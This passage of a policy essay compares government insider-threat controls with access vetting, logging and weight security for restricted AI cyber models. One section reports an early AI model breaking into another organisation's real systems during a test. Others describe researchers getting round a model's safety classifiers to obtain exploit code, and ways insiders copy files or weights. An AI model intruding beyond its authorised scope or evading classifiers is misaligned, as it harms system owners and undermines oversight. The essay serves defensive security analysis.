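| User activity monitoring | Records and alerts | Measured on planted insiders and simulated attacks |
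| Two-person control | Blocks | Expert judgement; auditors checked whether the NSA had installed it |
| Disabled removable media | Blocks | Expert judgement; officials counted the machines they had changed |
| Limits on bulk copying | Blocks | Expert judgement |
| Narrower access | Blocks | Arithmetic, and one inference from the theft of the CIA's hacking tools |

The evidence differs because detection is easier to test than blocking. Researchers can add a fictional theft to a month of logs and see whether their software finds it, without disturbing anyone. To test a block, an agency would have to have people try to remove marked files, count how often they succeeded, and measure how much the control delayed legitimate work. Such tests would cost much less than a large leak, but agencies don't appear to have published any for the controls in the table.

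The case for blocking is still good without those measurements. A disabled port stops an employee from copying files to a memory stick whether or not the employee looks suspicious, and it doesn't produce thousands of false alarms.

The benefit of two-person control probably depends on how often a leaker needs the second person. Suppose a colleague has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting each improper copy. A leaker who makes three copies has an 86% chance of making them all without being refused or reported (0.95³), but one who makes 20 has only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰). The control would then be more effective against someone like Snowden, who copied for months, than against someone like Winner, who printed one report. In practice, later copies might be easier, because a colleague who has approved several may stop paying attention.

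Limits on bulk copying also work better against large leaks than small ones. They would slow a leaker who wants an entire database, but a patient leaker could copy a little each day. Administrators would also need exemptions to do their jobs. Letting each person open fewer documents protects against both small and large leaks, since people cannot copy documents they cannot open.

The main weakness of blocking is that exceptions accumulate. Each new data transfer agent at the NSA presumably had a plausible reason to need the permission, and refusing any one of them would have delayed some work, so more and more people could bypass the block on removable media. Recording what these people do is still useful, and it would make sense for an agency to spend most of its analysts' time on them.

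### Staff time, privacy and lawful complaints

Investigating alerts takes skilled people. If each of Google's ten daily investigations took half a working day, the company would need five full-time analysts. Larger organisations need more. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger without allowing more false alarms, the share of attacks found fell by half.

Checking that organisations follow the rules also costs money. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA did over 4,600 security reviews of cleared contractors and documented 815 violations, according to GAO. It employed more than 470 people on this work and spent over $160 million, or about $35,000 per review, though the staff also had other duties.

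Monitoring also subjects innocent employees to investigation. PRODIGAL's target of five leads a day would come to 1,250 in a year of 250 working days. If every lead were about a different person, the company would investigate more than a fifth of its 5,500 employees each year, and nearly all of them would have done nothing wrong. Google's budget of ten leads a day is much less intrusive because its workforce is about 20 times as large.

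*When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) is a mathematical study of decoy files, which look valuable but exist only to attract insiders. An innocent employee may open one by accident, so an organisation might wait until somebody has opened two or three before accusing them. If nothing else changes, waiting protects innocent people but gives a real thief more time. If the organisation then adds decoys or monitors people for longer to catch as many thieves as before, the advantage for innocent staff can disappear. The best threshold depends on how much harm a false accusation does compared with a missed insider, which is more a question for managers and employees than for statisticians.

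Monitoring can also be intrusive. The PRODIGAL team replaced employees' names with codes and kept the records in a closed facility, but a working security office has to know whom to question. One of the project's detectors searched emails and messages for outbursts of strong or threatening language, and the team also planned to analyse the topics and mood of messages. Many loyal employees write angry emails about their managers, and they may stop, or switch to their own phones, once they know software is scoring them.

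Lawful whistleblowers face a more serious risk. Someone who suspects wrongdoing may read files outside their usual work, print a few as evidence and write to an inspector general for the first time. Anomaly detection could easily give that behaviour a high score. PRODIGAL's planted cases were all meant to represent misconduct, so the experiment could not show how often the system would have ranked an honest complainant near the top of the list.

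An employee who expects the security office to see a complaint may decide to say nothing, or may contact a journalist from home, where the agency does not monitor. Agencies could reduce this risk by excluding messages to inspectors general from their alerts and by letting someone outside the employee's chain of command decide whether to open a case. A leaker might try to exploit the exclusion, but sending secrets to an inspector general would not get them to a newspaper.

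## What follows for restricted AI models

Developers of restricted AI models rely on the same two safeguards as the government. They know much less about their applicants than the government does, but they usually have better records of what approved users do.

### Who can use the restricted models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company kept it from the general public but gave it to organisations such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation through a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was for them to fix important software before attackers had a similar model. More than 40 other organisations got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June the company extended the programme to about 150 more, which first had to meet its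 security requirements (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

OpenAI, a rival developer, was more open. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and two months later began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do towards verifying who uses them.

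The two companies' programmes have since become more alike. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for, and said Glasswing members would move to the most restricted one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules. OpenAI's scheme now has two tiers and is part of a product suite called Daybreak, according to its help pages.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | Users per organisation |
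|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration; description of the security work | No default limit |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | Also proof of the team's security work; the organisation attests to background checks | Up to 75 |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations | Also an in-depth review together with the US government | Up to 25 |
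| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity and intended use | No published limit |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Review of the organisation; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialised model | No published limit |

All three Anthropic tiers include Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by tier. Six months after Anthropic judged a Mythos model too risky to distribute widely, an independent researcher with a passport and a credible description of their work could apply for a newer Mythos model. Anthropic aimed to answer within two days.

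### Whom the checks cover

When an individual applies, the developer mainly checks the person's identity. Anthropic asks for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. OpenAI also checks a government ID, and since 1 September it has required individual members to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. These measures make it harder to apply under a false name or take over someone else's account, but they do little to show whether the real applicant will misuse the model. Neither company's published requirements include checks on debts or foreign contacts, or interviews with former colleagues.

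That makes them much less thorough than a clearance investigation, though this may matter less than it seems, because full investigations also predict leaking poorly. The difference in deterrence is probably bigger. A cleared person who gives away a secret risks years in prison, while someone who lends a colleague a login to an AI model may only have broken a contract and could expect to lose the account and perhaps a job.

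When an organisation applies, the developer checks the organisation and the person who submits the form. The organisation's own administrators then choose who uses the model. For the Red Team and Specialized tiers, Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that it runs background checks, but its published requirements don't define what the checks must include. Anthropic may therefore never have checked the person using the model. The State Department similarly trusted the military's vetting when it put its cables on SIPRNet.

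Anthropic limits which users an organisation can add more than the State Department did. In the two higher tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team it named in its application. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its users are blocked from the special access until it is back under, without anyone having to read a log.

OpenAI also gives customers a financial reason to choose users carefully. Its contract terms require a customer to cover third parties' claims if somebody uses the customer's approved credentials in breach of the agreement. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form for organisations that the identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

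### The order to shut out foreign nationals

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stricter safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

Three days later, Anthropic received a government order to cut off every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users'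 nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

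On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" (ITPro, *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI first released it as a preview to partners the government had approved.

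Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but others shared its doubts. More than 100 security experts and company leaders told the government that Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Many of them had some basis for comparison because they used competing models in their own work.

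Manning, Snowden and Teixeira were all American citizens, so a nationality test would not have screened them out. A ban on foreigners would probably stop some people with ties to hostile governments, but it would also exclude many foreign defenders and some of Anthropic's own engineers.

The episode showed how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic cut off both models within about a day of receiving the order. By contrast, WikiLeaks had had Manning's copies for months when the State Department disconnected its cable database from SIPRNet in November 2010. But withdrawing a model from everyone also takes it away from the people using it to fix software, so the measure is too disruptive to use against a single suspected leaker.

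### Outsiders who reportedly used Mythos Preview

A small group in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with information from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up, to guess where the model was online. It kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access about two weeks after the launch.

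Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The other details come from press reports, and nobody has alleged that the group copied the model's weights.

If the reports are accurate, this case resembles several above. Unapproved people benefited from a contractor's legitimate access, much as Snowden benefited from his colleagues' passwords. Outsiders used the model for two weeks even though Anthropic could in principle see every request, and the public first heard about it from journalists. Anthropic may have known earlier and kept quiet while it investigated, but the group's continued access makes that less likely.

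David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. No public evidence supports the claim about China, but its absence doesn't refute the claim, because a competent intelligence service would try to leave none.

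### Insiders at the developers

The best-documented insider case at a large AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had taken files about the chips and software that run Google's AI supercomputers, not model weights.

According to the indictment, Ding began uploading files to a personal cloud account in May 2022. He pasted their contents into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, eventually taking more than 1,000 files. In December 2023 Google questioned him about another upload, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Google found the earlier uploads only after learning that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as head of his own start-up. While he was in China that month,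 a colleague scanned his badge at an office in the United States.

Ding's theft went undetected for about 19 months, longer than Teixeira's leaks. Google was already running Facade, its detector for unusual file access, but it is not publicly known whether Facade flagged him. Much of what he copied may have been close to his own work, and Facade is worst at detecting that kind of theft.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, describes five levels of security, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker. The first should stop amateurs, and the second should stop professionals making opportunistic attempts. The third should stop insiders and criminal syndicates. The fourth is meant to withstand leading states' cyber operations, and the fifth is meant to withstand even those that a state treats as a top priority.

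The RAND researchers recommended an insider-threat programme, but several of their main proposals do not depend on spotting a disloyal employee. They advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely controlled systems, let fewer people access them, and harden the software through which staff use the model. An employee can run experiments on a model without being able to read its weights, just as Teixeira should have been able to service a network without being able to open the intelligence on it.

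Anthropic adopted some of these controls in May 2025, when it activated a stricter security standard called AI Safety Level 3. The standard required two people to authorise access to weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them. But Anthropic did not design it to stop sophisticated insiders, defined as people who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. These people could copy a model most easily. Anthropic stated this exclusion openly, and a company can reasonably start with more common attackers, but the exclusion leaves open the problem that agencies faced with Snowden.

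### Copying the weights

Weights are easier to protect than documents in one respect, because they are large. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the system lets out at most one megabyte a second, copying everything would take about 23 days, and a steady outflow at the maximum rate should be noticeable in that time. WikiLeaks may have failed to obtain the CIA's finished hacking tools partly for this reason.

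The large size of a model's weights helps protect them only if every route out is slow. Harold Martin accumulated at least 50 terabytes at home, and 2 terabytes now fit on a drive smaller than a matchbox. A developer that limits its network connections but lets engineers plug storage into the servers leaves open the kind of route Manning used to copy files onto CDs. Staff also have to move weights between data centres to train and run models, so some legitimate transfers will resemble theft, as administrators' transfers did at the NSA.

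A stolen model, like a stolen document, can remain secret if few people see it, but it gives the thief much more. A copy of the leaked diplomatic cables contains only what diplomats had written by 2010, while someone with a model's weights can keep using it to produce new attack code. Vetting developers' engineers is sensible because each of them could do so much harm, but the arithmetic of rare events applies to them too.

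### Sharing access to the model

Logs of a hosted model could be better than those of a classified network. An access log may record that Teixeira opened a report on Ukraine, but not what he planned to do with it. A developer can record the full text of each request and reply, and could see, for example, that an account approved for use on a bank's own software had begun examining a power company's.

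Many customers don't want the developer to keep their prompts, which may contain unreleased code or details of unfixed flaws. Anthropic requires data retention in its verification programme by default, though it exempts some organisations. It has also announced an arrangement for customers to store the logs in their own cloud accounts. When the automated system flags something, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

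This probably works well against one dishonest employee at a diligent company, because the customer knows who was assigned to which task and the developer can only guess. It works badly if the employee's manager prefers not to know, as in Teixeira's squadron, or if the whole organisation is misusing the model.

OpenAI has been testing a compromise called Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company a narrow warning signal without the prompts. OpenAI argued that risks often emerge over several requests rather than in a single one, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Customers that want zero retention must set up this system before using GPT-6 Cyber. It is unclear how well OpenAI can act on the signal, since someone would still have to decide, without seeing the prompts,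 whether the account belonged to an attacker or a busy security tester.

Developers can leave logs unread too. In August 2026 Anthropic found that an early version of one of its models had broken into another organisation's real systems during a test in January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the company had held the transcript all along. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the set containing the incident. The case involved a model's conduct, not a dishonest user, but it shows that the record of a serious event can go unread for months, even at the company that built the log.

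The follow-up search also shows that developers can now review records on a scale that the State Department could not in 2010. Anthropic ran a simple scan of about 481 million transcripts, then had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, more than any security office could have read by hand. If developers ran such reviews continuously, they could shorten detection lags considerably. But the models may dismiss real attacks, as the filter in Canale's experiments did.

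### When legitimate work looks like an attack

Finding a software flaw takes the same steps whether the person intends to repair or exploit it. Anthropic therefore sets the classifiers on its public models to block some requests that are probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. A professional tester would run into these blocks constantly, and the access programmes exist largely to remove them for approved people.

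An outside guide to the model's documentation, also titled *Project Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic monitored partners' use of Mythos Preview for misuse but did not block their exchanges. This put partners in a similar position to NSA administrators, and someone had to judge which suspicious-looking tasks were misuse.

The most useful fact for telling a legitimate test from an attack is whether the system's owner has agreed to it, and the model usually cannot establish that from a prompt. Anthropic requires in-house red teams, which attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. At present, Anthropic relies on the customer's word for this. A developer could go further by having the owner register the system's addresses and blocking attempts to attack anything else, which would apply the need-to-know principle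 to targets. This would be fairly practical for a bank testing its own servers, but less so for a researcher examining software that runs on millions of other people's machines.

Access also often extends beyond what the task requires, because the models are general-purpose. On Anthropic's Team plans, approval for the Defense tier applies to every user in the organisation, even those who do no security work. On larger plans, administrators can restrict the tier to particular roles, as Anthropic advises. The Defense Department gave similar advice to the owners of SIPRNet sites, with little success. Anthropic, however, backs its advice with user limits on the higher tiers.

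### Keeping the outputs

By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic. Until developers fix a flaw and users install the fix, a description of it is worth stealing. A restricted model can therefore create many new secrets, which staff at the partner organisations hold in ordinary files and bug reports. A US official told the Associated Press that an Anthropic Mythos model had also found vulnerabilities in classified systems.

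An approved user can take home a file of attack code, and closing the account doesn't recover it. The developer's log might help identify who leaked the code, because it records which user obtained it, much as stored printouts allegedly linked Perez-Lugones to a newspaper article. Identifying the person is harder if several partners independently found the same flaw with their models, or if the user rewrote the code before passing it on.

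Anthropic restricts how security firms share Claude's outputs with their clients. A firm that uses Claude to serve clients needs separate approval, and the clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. The clients cannot prompt the model or see its raw replies. OpenAI bars members from passing Daybreak access to outside users. Such rules reduce the number of people who handle dangerous output, but have no effect on the approved staff who produce it.

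Knowledge of a software flaw, unlike a state secret, becomes worthless once the flaw is fixed. In April Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of many unfixed flaws, which let it prove later that it had known the details without revealing them at the time. Faster repairs would protect against leakers, outside thieves and people who find the flaw on their own. Anthropic describes checking, disclosing and fixing flaws as the current bottleneck, so partners could be adding secrets that can be stolen faster than they eliminate them.

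### How many users before one leaks?

Wingrove and Metz put the number of firms with Mythos access at about 200 in June. If each firm had the 25 users that the Specialized tier now allows, 5,000 people would have access. If each person had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking a capability within seven months, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one leaker would again be about 39%.

The table extends this to other group sizes. Its last column gives the average wait before the first leak, assuming leaks are equally likely at any time and counting a period without a leak as the full seven months.

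| People with access | How the number arises | Chance of at least one leaker | Average wait, out of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 50 organisations, 25 users each | 12% | 6.6 months |
| 5,000 | 200 organisations, 25 users each | 39% | 5.5 months |
| 15,000 | 200 organisations, 75 users each | 78% | 3.6 months |
| 200,000 | The wider access Anthropic foresees | Practically 100% | 11 days |

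Only the user limits and rough numbers of organisations come from published sources. The last row is based on Anthropic's statement that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. The risk of users leaking is a guess. If they leaked at the rate implied by Herbig's known cases, about one person in 2 million a year, the chance of a leak among 5,000 people over seven months would be only about one in 700.

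The reported Discord incident suggests that insiders share access far more often than this lower rate implies. Espionage is rare partly because people are afraid to commit it, whereas letting friends try a famous new model takes little effort and may not feel like a betrayal. The same person would probably be much less willing to steal weights, so a single rate for "leaking" would hide a large difference between the two. Developers could estimate the rate of shared access from accounts they have closed, but they have not published those figures.

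### Seven months of exclusivity

A leak matters most while outsiders have nothing comparable. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months. State secrets can stay valuable for much longer. Leaking the names of informants, for instance, may be dangerous even decades later.

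Five of the eleven people in the earlier table of detection lags went unidentified for more than seven months, and so did Ding. If someone who stole a model's weights went unidentified for that long, rivals might have built an equivalent model by then. An arrest would then come too late to preserve the developer's lead. It could still deter others, and it would matter more if the developer's next model were another seven months ahead, since the thief might otherwise steal that one too.

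The short lead is also the best argument for vetting. Vetting would almost certainly fail at some point over decades, but it has a reasonable chance of working for seven months, especially with a small group. Even in the 5,000-person example, the average wait before a leak is five and a half months, and defenders could repair a great deal of software in that time. Shared access need not end the lead, because the developer can close the account, but stolen weights would end the lead over whoever has them.

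People who put more emphasis on limiting access can argue from the same arithmetic that keeping groups small helps more than judging people well. Cutting the number of users at each of 200 organisations from 75 to 25 adds almost two months to the average wait before a leak. Limits on copying the model weights offer even stronger protection. If no employee can copy the weights alone, it matters much less that a background check missed one employee's debts, or that another's loyalties changed in their third year.

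The two positions conflict mainly over access, where limits do real harm. A hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may need the model as much as Apple does, and every organisation left out has to defend itself with something weaker. Anthropic started with about 50 organisations and now accepts individual applicants, which suggests that it found a small group hard to justify for long. Almost nobody outside the developer and its hosts needs a copy of the weights, so strict limits on those would inconvenience a few hundred engineers at most and leave the defenders' access unchanged.
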